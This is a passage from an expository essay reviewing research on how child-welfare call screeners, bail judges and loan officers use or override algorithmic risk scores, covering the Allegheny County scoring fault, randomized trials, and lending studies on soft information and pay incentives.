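De-Arteaga and her coauthors thought experience might have protected these workers, because many had screened calls for years without a score and knew how to read the raw records. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this idea in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) by dividing the county's 76 call screeners into three groups. Eleven senior workers had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, 16 junior workers had started afterwards, and 49 were temporary.

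Junior workers followed the score slightly more closely than senior workers. Each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for junior workers and 0.8 for senior workers, after adjusting for the allegations, the family and the supervisor. But among families with the same displayed score, all three groups more often investigated those whose score was too low, by 14 percentage points for senior and temporary workers and 15 for junior workers.

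Workers were probably reacting to the facts that the fault had hidden from the tool, or to what the caller said about the family, rather than restoring the missing points. Across all workers, an understated score went with a 12-point rise in investigations, while one extra point on the score went with a rise of only 1.1. Workers therefore treated a family with an understated score as if its score were about 11 points higher, although few scores were more than five points off.

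The comparison by experience is limited because screeners only recommend a decision. A supervisor makes the final one, so an experienced supervisor could have corrected a new worker's mistake. Researchers also disagree about when the fault ended. Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to February 2019, while others at Carnegie Mellon treat the displayed scores as correct from the beginning of 2018.

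### Scores that were too high

Workers had more trouble with overstated scores. In the 2020 paper, they investigated 66% of all flagged referrals and 57% of those flagged by mistake. The paper presents the lower figure as a sign that workers overrode wrong flags more readily. But the 2022 data contain only 41 mistakenly flagged referrals. If the earlier analysis had about as many, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 72%.

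The 2022 paper compares the wrongly flagged referrals with unflagged ones that had similar corrected scores. The odds that workers would investigate were about 2.4 times as high for the flagged referrals, and investigators seemed less likely to find a reason to open a case in those cases. Neither result met the paper's strict standard for statistical significance. Still, they suggest that the flag led to some needless investigations, which would be the kind of automation bias that critics of scores expect.

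Far more referrals, about 2,500, had scores that were too high but did not trigger a flag. Here, too, workers' decisions fell between what the displayed and corrected scores implied. Cheng and Chouldechova found that, among families with the same displayed score, workers investigated a share about four percentage points lower when the score was too high than when it was accurate. Among families with the same corrected score, they investigated a slightly larger share of those whose displayed score was too high. Workers seem to have partly discounted the inflated scores.

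Large errors were not easier to catch either. In the 2022 paper, the more a score overstated the risk, the more likely workers were to investigate, while the agency opened cases for about the same share of investigated families. That could mean workers copied large errors too, or that the families with badly inflated scores had other problems.

A score that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high, because the worker can find a fact that contradicts it, such as three earlier reports. When the score is too high, she finds nothing alarming in the records but can't know whether the score reflects something she missed among hundreds of data elements. Like bail judges, workers have more to fear from being too lenient than from being too strict, so they may investigate when either the file or the score looks bad. This helps protect children whose scores are too low, but it can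 lead to unnecessary investigations of families whose scores are too high.

### What workers know that the score does not

Hotline workers were better placed than most bail judges to catch errors. They had the correct records in another database, and they had more time, since taking a call and writing the report takes 25 to 35 minutes on average. They also gathered the facts before running the tool, so they had usually formed an opinion before seeing a score.

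The tool did not list the facts behind its score. De-Arteaga and her coauthors point out that this could have made workers either more or less likely to catch errors. If the screen had shown "0 previous reports", a worker might have spotted the error, or she might have trusted the summary and never opened the records.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, watched nine call screeners and four supervisors at work in July 2021 and interviewed them. Some workers said the tool did not properly take the current allegation into account. One screener handled a report of a mother allegedly using drugs and neglecting four children. The score was 11, which the screener considered low. She recommended an investigation because of the drug allegation, the young children, a recent truancy report and untreated dental problems.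 She said one or two of these would not have been enough.

Another family scored 20 after a judge asked the agency to investigate. The family had a long history of reports and more than 50 contacts with public behavioral health services. But the child was already in custody, and the worker saw no use in visiting the home. Workers also discounted scores when the agency had just investigated the same complaint, or when divorced parents kept reporting each other.

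These examples fit the view that officials use private information to correct scores. They also show workers departing from scores that were calculated correctly. For example, the tool would still have given the jailed child's family a 20 if every lookup had worked. It is harder to tell whether such departures are right on average, because the researchers did not follow the families afterwards, and a worker describing her reasoning to a visitor may make it sound more careful than it usually is.

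Nine of the 13 thought the tool gave scores that were too high to families who had used many public services and too low to families who had not. The county states in its FAQ that, for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families without benefits received. Workers could still be right that poor families score higher overall, since poorer people also leave more records in public clinics and courts.

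### Racial gaps with and without the tool

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a corrected score of 15 or more, a threshold that gives roughly the same overall investigation rate as the workers' decisions. Under this policy, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children between August 2016 and May 2018. Workers who had the tool investigated 62% of Black children and 53% of white children.

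The gap therefore fell from 20 percentage points to 9. For about 22% of all Black children and 18% of all white children, workers dismissed calls that would have been investigated based on the score alone. For about 13% of Black children and 19% of white children, they investigated calls that would have been dismissed. Workers often departed from the score for both groups, which suggests that they were judging individual calls rather than aiming for racial balance.

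Two other analyses examined how the gap changed after the county introduced the tool. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared referrals before and after August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) did the same with records from 2010 to 2020.

| | Racial gap in investigations before the tool | Gap with workers using the tool | Gap if the county followed the score mechanically |
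|---|---|---|---|
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2022 version | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | 11 points | 9 points | 20 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 11 points | about 8 points | not estimated |

The first study compares referrals that include a Black child with all others, while the second compares individual Black and white children. They also cover different years. Both find that workers using the tool had a smaller racial gap than the score alone would have had, but they differ on whether the tool narrowed the gap that existed before it.

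Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool cut the gap between Black and white families by 31%, and by 48% among families with the same score. They find the largest effect among high-risk referrals, where the default was to investigate. Before the tool, workers had investigated Black families about six percentage points more often than white families at the same level of predicted risk. A default that applied to everyone with a high score would have narrowed that difference. The study also found smaller differences between individual workers after the tool was introduced.

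These results can both be true, even though workers narrowed the gap in one study by departing from the score and in the other by following it. If workers sometimes overreacted to race or to things associated with it, a common default would make them more consistent. If the score gave too much weight to a family's history with public services, workers who knew about the current allegation could correct for that.

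The policy of following the score mechanically is hypothetical, and the county says it has never meant to automate these decisions. The before-and-after comparison describes what the county did, but other changes could have affected the results, such as the amendments to Pennsylvania's child-protection law that took effect at the end of 2014.

Rittenhouse and colleagues partly address this in their analysis of removals from home, which compares calls that the tool could influence with abuse allegations that the law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract to the county. They disclose this and say the county did not commission the study, but an independent team should repeat the analysis.

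The county commissioned a 2019 evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University. As Cheng and colleagues summarize it, the tool improved the accuracy of decisions to investigate, may have slightly reduced the accuracy of decisions to dismiss, and did not reduce the number of investigations. It narrowed the racial gap in investigations but may have widened the racial gap in accuracy. The evaluation gives some support to each side and covers only the tool's first two years.

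A racial gap in investigations can also exist without errors. If more Black children than white children in the county's calls were in danger, an accurate system would investigate more of them, and closing the gap would leave some of them at risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that before the tool, workers were 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate calls about Black children than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If that estimate is right, most of the old gap was unwarranted. But the estimate depends on how future maltreatment is measured, and the available measures mostly come from the agency itself.

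The scoring fault also complicates these comparisons because it understated scores more often for Black families and overstated them more often for white families. At the same displayed score, workers investigated Black families 3.5 percentage points more often. Cheng and Chouldechova found that this difference shrank to almost nothing once they accounted for the direction of the error. An auditor who had only the displayed scores would have attributed the difference to bias among the workers.

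### Outcomes that the agency decides

Nobody knows the right answer for each Allegheny call, because the county knows only whether an investigator opened a case and whether a judge ordered a removal, and both depend on what the agency does.

Cheng and colleagues found that following the score mechanically would have been right 51.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for workers who had the tool. They counted an investigation as right if the child was removed within two years or somebody reported the family again within two months, and a dismissal as right if neither happened. By this standard the score did better than the workers, as Angelova and colleagues found in bail. But few investigated children are removed or reported again within those periods, so dismissing every call would probably be right more often than either. The measure also favors the score because developers trained it to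 predict almost the same events.

Workers told the researchers that a child's removal from home was a poor guide to the decisions they were making. One said that a child becomes more likely to be removed once the agency is involved, because only the agency can remove children. Another said that many removals follow conflict between a teenager and a parent, without any abuse. Workers mostly looked for immediate dangers, such as a home with no food, whereas the tool makes predictions two years ahead.

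Suppose two children are in equal danger, but one lives in a neighborhood where teachers and clinics report families more often. The agency receives several reports about that child and eventually removes her, but never learns how the other child is doing. A tool trained on these records will give the first child the higher score. A worker who follows the tool will investigate her, her removal will count as a correct prediction, and the county will be unable to find a mistake by the worker or the tool in its records.

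The same problem affects the best evidence that hotline workers correct errors. The investigators who opened cases for families with understated scores never saw the scores, so the scores could not have influenced them directly. But they worked for the same agency as the hotline worker and could read the same history. Their agreement with her is therefore stronger evidence that two trained people see a family alike than that a child was in danger.

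The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has raised a related objection to the tool's design. It argues that the developers made policy decisions that looked like technical choices, such as how many families to call high risk and whether old records that a family can't change should keep raising its score.

Using the highest score on each call is one such choice. Each number from 1 to 20 covers a twentieth of the children in the developers' data, so 15% of those children have a removal score of 18 or more. A family with three children is flagged if any of them scores that high. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. Siblings share parents and records, so the true figure is between 15% and 39%, but large families will be flagged more often even if no single child is at greater risk. During the fault, 26% of referrals qualified for a flag under the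 corrected scores.

The county has answered critics by saying that the tool informs workers and never decides for them, and that refusing to use the most accurate tool available could be unethical. Workers' response to the fault gives the first claim some support, since they did depart from wrong scores. The second claim depends on what the tool predicts accurately. In November 2018 the county introduced a version that no longer predicts repeat calls or uses public-assistance records, and that adds birth records. Most of the evidence about workers and wrong scores therefore concerns the earlier version.

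Some evidence suggests that the scores track real harm. A study by the tool's developers, which Cheng and colleagues cite, found that children with higher scores on the newer version were treated in hospital for injuries at higher rates. Hospitals record injuries whether or not the agency has investigated, so this outcome depends less on the agency's own decisions than removal from the home does.

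### Randomized trials

In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report a randomized trial of a similar tool in Colorado. Workers deciding which reports to investigate saw the tool's prediction in a random part of 4,681 cases but not in the rest. In hospital records, admissions for injuries were 29% lower among children whose cases came with a prediction.

This design avoids two of the problems with the Allegheny evidence. Chance determined which cases got the tool, so the two groups of families should have been alike. The hospital data also cover children whom the agency chose not to investigate, so the result does not depend on investigators' findings. This is the best evidence in child welfare that people make better decisions when they have a score. But injury admissions are rare, so the estimate depends on a small number of children, and the true effect could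 be considerably smaller.

Grimon and Mills found that the workers improved by paying more attention to information that complemented the prediction, not by following the tool more closely. Perhaps a worker who can quickly see whether the family's history is alarming can spend her few minutes on the new allegation. The finding fits the view that officials correct scores. It also suggests that a study of agreement rates would miss the main benefit, because the tool changed how workers used the rest of the file.

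The trial also found less agency contact with Black children, but Rittenhouse and colleagues note that only about 4% of the children involved with the agency there were Black. In a trial of this size, that would be fewer than 200 cases. In Allegheny County, by contrast, more than half of referrals involve a Black child.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a second trial in Northampton County, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, and supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. When supervisors had the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave their families more services. Decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Fewer families were reported again for maltreatment, and the researchers found no sign that the score widened racial disparities.

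These supervisors did move toward the score, and the fall in new reports suggests that they were right to. But some of the fall could come directly from the extra placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that a neighbor or teacher might report. There is also a risk that a score will look more accurate simply because people act on it. Allegheny's score predicts placement, and supervisors who see a high score may place more children. Allegheny reduces this risk by hiding the score from investigators.

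Neither trial shows what happens when a score is wrong. Both compare decisions made with a score to decisions made without one, averaging over cases where the score helped and cases where it misled. In Colorado, workers might have caught most of the tool's errors, or they might have copied some errors but gained more from its correct predictions.

### A test with planted errors

Uncertainty remains about the Allegheny fault because it did not affect families at random. A planned test could assign errors at random. An agency could remove the names from files of past calls and ask its hotline workers to decide them again. Each worker would get some files with the right score, some with a score six points too low and some with a score six points too high. Every file would appear in all three versions, each seen by different workers.

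Because the files would be the same, any difference in decisions would come from the score. The researchers would not need to know which children had really been in danger, and the circular outcomes would not matter. The test could also separate overstated from understated scores, and small errors from large ones if it varied their size. If workers investigated 70% of a set of files with the right score and 40% with the low one, they would be copying the score, but if they investigated 70% either way, they would be relying on the file.

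The test would need about 355 decisions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change, such as from 30% to 40% of calls dismissed. Three versions would take about 1,065 decisions. An office like Allegheny's, with 27 regular screeners, could collect them if each worker decided about 40 files. At 20 minutes a file, that is about 13 hours per worker and 355 hours in all. If each worker's decisions tended to resemble one another, the test would need more decisions.

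Workers would know that no child's safety depended on their answers, and they would not hear the caller's voice. They might also become suspicious of the real score after learning that some test scores had been false. A little suspicion could be useful, but workers who stopped trusting the score would lose whatever benefit the Colorado trial measured. The agency would have to tell them which scores had been false and that the live tool was unaffected.

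Planting errors in live calls would be more realistic but much harder to justify. The office's two-step process, in which the screener recommends and the supervisor decides, offers one possible safeguard. A screener could see a false score and record a recommendation, and the software would then show both of them the right score before the supervisor decided. But the false score might have shaped the screener's written report, which the supervisor would read. If a call were dismissed for that reason, the harm to the child could far outweigh the value of the test.

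An agency could learn nearly as much by withholding the score from a random share of live calls, as the Colorado trial did, and regularly recalculating old scores to find faults as they occur. The agency would then know how workers treat a family with an understated score when they don't see the score, the comparison missing from Allegheny. It would have to wait for faults to happen, and there might be none. The think tank FREOPP argues for such tools, citing a 2026 issue brief on them from the federal Administration for Children and Families. Jurisdictions that got federal grants that year to pilot predictive analytics could randomly withhold scores from the first day, before workers came to depend on them.

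Planted errors would test only miscalculated scores. Most wrong scores are calculated correctly, but the family's future turns out differently than predicted, so recalculating won't reveal the mistake. To study those scores, an agency would have to link its calls to hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did, and follow the children whose calls it dismissed as well as the ones it visited.

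## Loan officers and credit scores

A lender usually knows within months whether a borrower is paying, while a child-welfare agency may never learn what happened to a child whose case it dismissed. Lenders can also experiment more freely than courts or agencies. A lender can change the software for half of its staff and compare the results, but a court has to justify treating two similar defendants differently.

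The selective labels problem arises here too with refused applicants, but officers decide how much to lend as well as whether to lend. An officer who doubts a borrower can cut a $1,000 request to $500, and the lender then sees whether the borrower repays the $500.

Economists who study lending distinguish hard information, such as income and past defaults, from soft information, which comes from contact with the borrower and is hard to record or check. Soft information is the lending equivalent of a judge's private information. *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) describes loan officers at BancaMia, a Colombian bank for very small businesses, who might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the average price of a meal. An officer can enter the estimate in a form, but nobody else can check the count.

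### What officers know and what they miss

Loan officers can have useful soft information and still use the information in the application file poorly. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a Chinese small-business lender that had no scoring algorithm from 2011 to 2015. Officers read the application, phoned the borrower if they wished, and chose the size of the loan. The lender assigned borrowers to officers at random, so each officer saw a similar mix.

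Liu trained a model on the recorded facts to predict repayment, then simulated giving larger loans to the people the model rated most likely to repay. In the simulation, the lender's profit was at least 38% higher, but a borrower who repays a small loan might not repay a larger one.

Liu also trained a model of each officer's decisions, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did with New York's bail judges. The part of the Chinese loan officers' decisions that the model couldn't predict was a strong predictor of whether borrowers repaid, whereas for the judges that part seemed to be mostly noise. Apparently the officers learned something on the phone that wasn't in the file.

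Officers were weaker at using the information in the file. Liu found 147 recorded variables that helped predict repayment, but officers used only 25 to 56 of them. They also overreacted to strikingly bad accounting figures and lent those borrowers too little. However, seeing such a figure also led them to gather more useful soft information by phone.

Other adjustments add little that an algorithm couldn't predict from the bank's records. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, examined 37,449 credit ratings of business customers at a large US bank. A scorecard rated each customer from 1 to 15, and a manager could then change the rating. Algorithms trained on the bank's records reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy, mainly from financial data. Some of the records covered matters that are harder to quantify, such as the quality of the borrower's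 management. If managers also relied on unrecorded information, it rarely changed the rating. Harding and Vasconcelos could not test whether the changes improved the ratings, because the data contained only 359 defaults.

### A slider on the recommended credit line

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a score. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later, not banks. They subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that used a neural network to score each customer from 0 to 100 and recommend a credit line. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, so it could hardly examine each one.

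In November 2018 the researchers randomly chose about half of the suppliers to receive a new feature. It showed the recommended credit line as a point on a slider, which the user could move up or down to reflect "your expertise and private information". The other suppliers saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommendation by 18% more than those without it. They moved credit from their safest customers toward customers with lower scores, without lending more in total. Over the next two months, they had a 13% larger reduction in late payments than suppliers without the slider, and fewer of their customers' debts went to collection agencies. Their customers' scores at the credit bureau Experian, which does not use Credit2B's lending data, also improved by two to three points more.

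The gains came from privately held customers with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The slider made no detectable difference for publicly traded companies or for private ones with a social media account. Costello and colleagues infer that the software already gets much of the relevant information from public sources, and that a supplier's own knowledge matters when there is little public information about a business.

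The better payments may not be due to private information, since a customer short of cash may pay the most generous supplier first. In one message in the suppliers' files, a customer promised to pay eventually because "you were cool enough to give us 45 day terms". The rise in Experian scores suggests that this preference isn't the whole explanation, but two months is a short time to judge a loan. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board, as the paper discloses.

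The experiment also did not compare people with the machine alone. Even before the slider was introduced, the average loan differed from the recommended credit line by 62%, because many suppliers already let their staff depart from it. The result therefore shows the value of somewhat more discretion for suppliers who know their customers well.

### When officers overrule a refusal

At one lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made a recommendation and an officer has made the final decision. The company brought officers back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk. It also wanted to reach more small businesses, for which soft information was likely to matter more.

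*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 under the newest arrangement. The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, a loan size, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and must write down the reasons for the decision.

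The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample, and very few borrowers failed to repay. This doesn't necessarily mean the AI was too strict, because some people may have repaid loans they could not afford. The lender may take the unusual step of contacting a late borrower's relatives and business associates to shame him into paying, and China has no personal bankruptcy. The AI recommends refusal whenever the risk is above the company's limit, so a loan officer who overrides it may disagree with the limit rather than with the AI's estimate of the risk. The same ambiguity affects the commissioner's overrides in Dane County.

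To find out whether soft information helped, researchers would need to compare the applicants whom officers approved against the AI's advice with those whom both the officer and the AI turned down. Chinese privacy law bars the company from keeping records of refused applicants. Chen and colleagues argue that the missing records don't matter because the officer and the AI agreed in those cases. That is reasonable for measuring how much officers changed, but not for judging how well they chose. Suppose the AI recommends refusing 100 people, 90 of whom would repay. An officer who approves 50 of them at random will see about 45 repay, without using any soft information.

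Chen and colleagues estimated what each approved loan would have earned on the AI's terms. The average profit was 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms, about 9% more than the 12,109 yuan estimated for the AI's. But on about 43% of the loans, the AI's terms would have earned more.

Officers mostly earned the company more by lending more. In an example from Chen and colleagues' paper, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 and the company made 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much with half the limit, and that the company would then have made 3,491 yuan. They credit the officer with the difference.

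But the company would then have had another 50,000 yuan to lend. If it had lent that money to a similar borrower on the AI's terms, it would have earned 6,982 yuan in total, 3,491 from each loan, which is more than the officer's loan earned. The officer added value only if the company had no other good borrower for the money.

The study is more informative about which of the officers' decisions did well compared with the AI's terms. An officer's contribution is the officer's profit minus the estimated profit on the AI's terms, as a percentage of the amount borrowed. The table shows the contribution for loans with a given feature relative to loans without it.

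| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help repay | 13% | +0.5 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.4 |
| Officer's notes were among the longest quarter | 25% | +0.4 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | 14% | +0.2 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.2 |
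| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.5 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1.0 |
| Officer was behind the usual pace of approvals that day | 41% | −0.7 |
| Employee who took the application worked in a remote area | 13% | −0.6 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.5 |
| Officer approved the loan right before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.4 |
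| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours | 26% | −0.2 |

The top five rows support the idea that soft information helps. However, officers write their notes to justify a decision, and an officer who wants to lend a lot more than the AI recommended may write more. When Chen and colleagues assumed that the borrower would have drawn the same amount under either limit, except where the AI's limit was too low to allow it, only two of the five links with soft information remained significant.

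They interpret a request for documents that the AI had already processed as a sign of algorithm aversion, the distrust of a machine that does the job better. But an official carefully checking the machine's work would make the same request. Laws on human oversight require this kind of checking, although here it was associated with worse results.

### Pay and conflicts of interest

An officer may override a recommendation badly because he misjudges the borrower, or because he gains from the loan even if the company doesn't. At the Zhejiang company, the number of loans approved was an important target. A large screen in the meeting room showed each officer's progress in real time, and officers who had fallen behind made less profitable changes to the AI's terms. Officers also did worse with borrowers from their home province. Shared origins might have given them better soft information, so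 the result suggests favoritism outweighed any such advantage.

These signs of conflicting interests held up better than the signs of soft information. All three remained significant when Chen and colleagues assumed borrowers would have drawn the same amount either way.

In July 2024 the company began evaluating officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their recent loans. Afterwards, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and the losses on loans to people from the officer's home province were no longer significant. But the losses from falling behind colleagues grew, as did those associated with distrust of the AI. Perhaps officers trusted their own judgment more once they were responsible for defaults. The company separated its lending staff from its sales staff at about the same time, so the new evaluation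 rule may not explain all of these changes.

Conflicts of interest also appear in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomized experiment in auto lending. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on riskier and more complex ones. The gap was also wider at the underwriting thresholds where employees' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues describe the conflict as an incentive to underprice loans to win the customer.

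If underwriters do worse than the algorithm because complex files overwhelm them, the lender needs better software or simpler files, but if the cause is pay that rewards bad loans, it needs a different bonus. The auto-lending results suggest both problems exist. However, Jansen and colleagues compared the algorithm with human underwriting and did not test officers who see the algorithm's recommendation and can override it.

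Officers also tend to depart from the algorithm in the direction their employers reward. In Zhejiang, where the company rewarded the number of approvals, officers often approved loans that the AI would have refused and, according to the company, rarely refused loans that it would have approved. The US bank in Harding and Vasconcelos's study evaluates loan officers by how much business they bring in and rating managers by how much risk the bank takes on, and the managers raised the scorecard's risk rating more often than they lowered it. These companies differ in many other ways, but the pattern resembles that of judges who lean toward the decision they are less likely to be blamed for.

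An override can be reasonable even if it leads to late payments. In the slider experiment, suppliers who could adjust the credit line had more late payments from customers that several suppliers were competing for. They may have accepted this to win business, since their orders rose by 68% more than those of other suppliers. That increase is hard to believe when total lending didn't change, and the order data include customers' projections. Still, a supplier can reasonably accept a slower payer in exchange for a sale, which a score that predicts only late payment does not take into account.

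A lender could test whether poor overrides come from incentives or a lack of skill by paying a random half of its officers for repayment and the other half for the number of loans. If the officers paid for repayment made better overrides, the bonus for loan volume was the problem. If both groups made equally poor overrides, the officers probably lacked the knowledge or skill to improve on the score.

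### The effect of knowing that a score is coming

A score can change a decision before anyone sees the score. Paravisini and Schoar showed this in a study of BancaMia, which introduced a credit score in 2010. Until then, the loan officer presented each application to a committee that also included the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. The committee could approve the loan, refuse it, send the officer back for more information or refer the application to a regional manager. It almost never refused, so its main task was to choose the loan amount.

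Regional managers earned four to eight times as much as loan officers, but committees had little reason to avoid referring difficult cases to them. Committee members received bonuses based on the number, size and repayment of their branch's loans, whether the committee or the regional manager had made the decision.

The researchers randomized applications as each one came up for discussion, so officers could not know in advance which would have a score:

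- In the control group, the committee decided without a score.
- In another group, the committee saw the score when it began its discussion.
- In the remaining group, the committee knew that a score was coming but had to make an interim decision before seeing it.

Committees that saw the score at the start spent more time on difficult applications and made half as many referrals to regional managers. The reason isn't clear from this result alone. Committee members may have learned something about the borrower from the score, or they may not have wanted to look lazy to their colleagues by referring a case that was easy according to the score.

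The group that decided before seeing the score makes it possible to separate the two explanations. As an invented example, suppose control committees settle 60 of 100 difficult applications themselves, while committees waiting for the score settle 66 before they see it and a total of 68 afterwards. The first six extra cases must come from extra effort or the wish to look competent, because the committees had no new information yet. Only the other two can come from the information in the score.

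In the trial, 75% of the increase came before the committee saw the score. Some of that early increase may have come from having to state an interim decision, and the effect may fade once scores are routine. The average loan size and default rate did not change, so committees took over difficult cases from regional managers without making noticeably worse loans.

Committees made their interim decisions before anyone had seen the score, so a wrong score could not have influenced them. After seeing it, committees never reversed an interim refusal, and they sent a case they had already decided to a regional manager only once. This is limited evidence that people stand by what they have written down, because refusals were rare. It contrasts with Fogliato and colleagues' online participants, who moved closer to the score when they had answered before seeing it.

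Scores can also reduce effort. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a study that Tian Lu of Arizona State University and his coauthors are still writing up, tested AI recommendations in the purchasing department of a Chinese environmental technology company. According to Lu's research page, when buyers saw the recommendations themselves, they worked less and relied on them too much, and costs rose. When only their managers saw the recommendations, the buyers worked harder. This fits the Colombian result. People seem to prepare more carefully when someone else can check their work against a score than when they can rely on the score themselves.

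### Asking officers to challenge a recommendation

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment that varied what loan evaluators saw. The experiment did not test an instruction to disagree, but it is often cited in support of lenders asking officers to question recommendations they follow too readily. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview with Lu, introduces it as evidence that officers do better when encouraged to evaluate recommendations critically.

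Each evaluator decided on an application alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. Some evaluators had limited information about the applicant and others had a lot. In each group, some also saw the main factors behind the recommendation.

The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale made the collaboration less valuable when they had little information and more valuable when they had a lot. This makes sense, because an evaluator who reads that the algorithm relied on a person's income needs to know other things about the person to judge whether that was wise. Since every evaluator decided alone first, the experiment can't show whether that step improved the final decisions.

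Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a small number of corrections. Disagreeing with the algorithm too often made decisions worse. Evaluators were most likely to make a useful correction when the factors in the rationale seemed to contradict one another. They wrongly refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted.

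Suppose an algorithm is right about 90 of 100 applicants. An evaluator who overrides it five times and catches four of its ten mistakes raises the number of correct decisions to 90 + 4 − 1 = 93. An evaluator who overrides it 30 times and catches eight mistakes also reverses 22 correct recommendations, which leaves 90 + 8 − 22 = 76. Overrides help only if more than half of them are right, and random overrides of this algorithm would be right only one time in ten. Telling evaluators to be skeptical in general may therefore do harm, while telling them to look for a particular warning sign may help.

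Lu's research page describes two experiments that gave prompts to microloan evaluators. One prompt told evaluators that they were the main decision-makers. They processed information more deeply, used the AI's advice more selectively and felt more responsible, but the summary reports only that their decisions got no worse. The other prompt asked evaluators to consider the borrower's perspective and circumstances, and their decisions became more accurate. Neither paper has been published in a journal yet, and the summaries give no figures, so it is too early to say how much such prompts help.

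### When adjustments help and when they hurt

Earlier research on discretion in lending is also divided. Costello and colleagues cite two studies. Degryse and colleagues (2013) found that officers' discretion helped predict defaults beyond what public information showed, while Puri and colleagues (2011) found that loans approved on discretion performed no differently from others. The economist James Wang (2014) concluded that loan officers were valuable despite their biases, even compared with an automated model that had extensive hard information and repayment data.

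Distinguishing complex loans from opaque borrowers resolves much of the disagreement. A complex loan comes with many recorded facts that interact, which a computer handles well. Jansen and colleagues found that people did worst relative to the computer on such loans, and Liu found that officers ignored most of the useful variables. An opaque borrower has few recorded facts, so someone who knows the borrower can add information. The slider helped suppliers with customers of this kind.

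People also add more when they start from the score than when they replace it with their own judgment. Liu's officers had to process the whole file themselves, and their mistakes in doing so outweighed what they gained from soft information. Suppliers with the slider kept the neural network's assessment of the recorded facts and changed it only where they thought they knew better. Even when people start from the score, pay incentives can make the result worse, as they seem to have done for the Zhejiang officers who were behind on approvals.

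These advantages may not last, because some soft information is becoming easier to fake. In an experiment that Lu describes, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and researchers varied the share written with help from a large language model from none to 75%. At 15% to 30%, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers and defaults did not rise. At 60% to 75%, the applications read so much alike that evaluators put in less effort and became more cautious, refusing more good applicants without catching more bad ones. A phone call or a visit is harder to polish than a written application, so soft information from direct contact may hold its value longer.

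None of these studies deliberately gave loan officers wrong scores, so they can't directly show how often loan officers follow one. The Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one, comes closer to testing that.

### From loan officers to judges

A bail judge typically has less soft information than a lender. The Zhejiang officer talks to the applicant for half an hour and can ask about a lawsuit or a drop in sales. A supplier may have traded with a customer for years. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had little more than a written report. The Dane County commissioner heard from two lawyers, which put him closer to the lenders whose adjustments helped, and he was the one who did better than the recommendation.

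The risk scores shown to judges, however, leave more mistakes to find. Vaccaro and Waldo found COMPAS right in 65% of their cases, so someone who overrode it at random would be right about a third of the time, compared with one time in ten in the example of the accurate lending algorithm. The algorithm's accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain judges' poor record against the score. It seems more likely that judges have too little useful information about the defendant or rely heavily on the wrong facts.

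Judges also have no bonus that depends on how their decisions turn out, so they face no pressure to meet an approval target but also get no reward for good overrides. A lender whose loan officers judge risk badly loses its own money and has a reason to find out. When a judge jails someone who would have come to court, the defendant suffers most of the harm.

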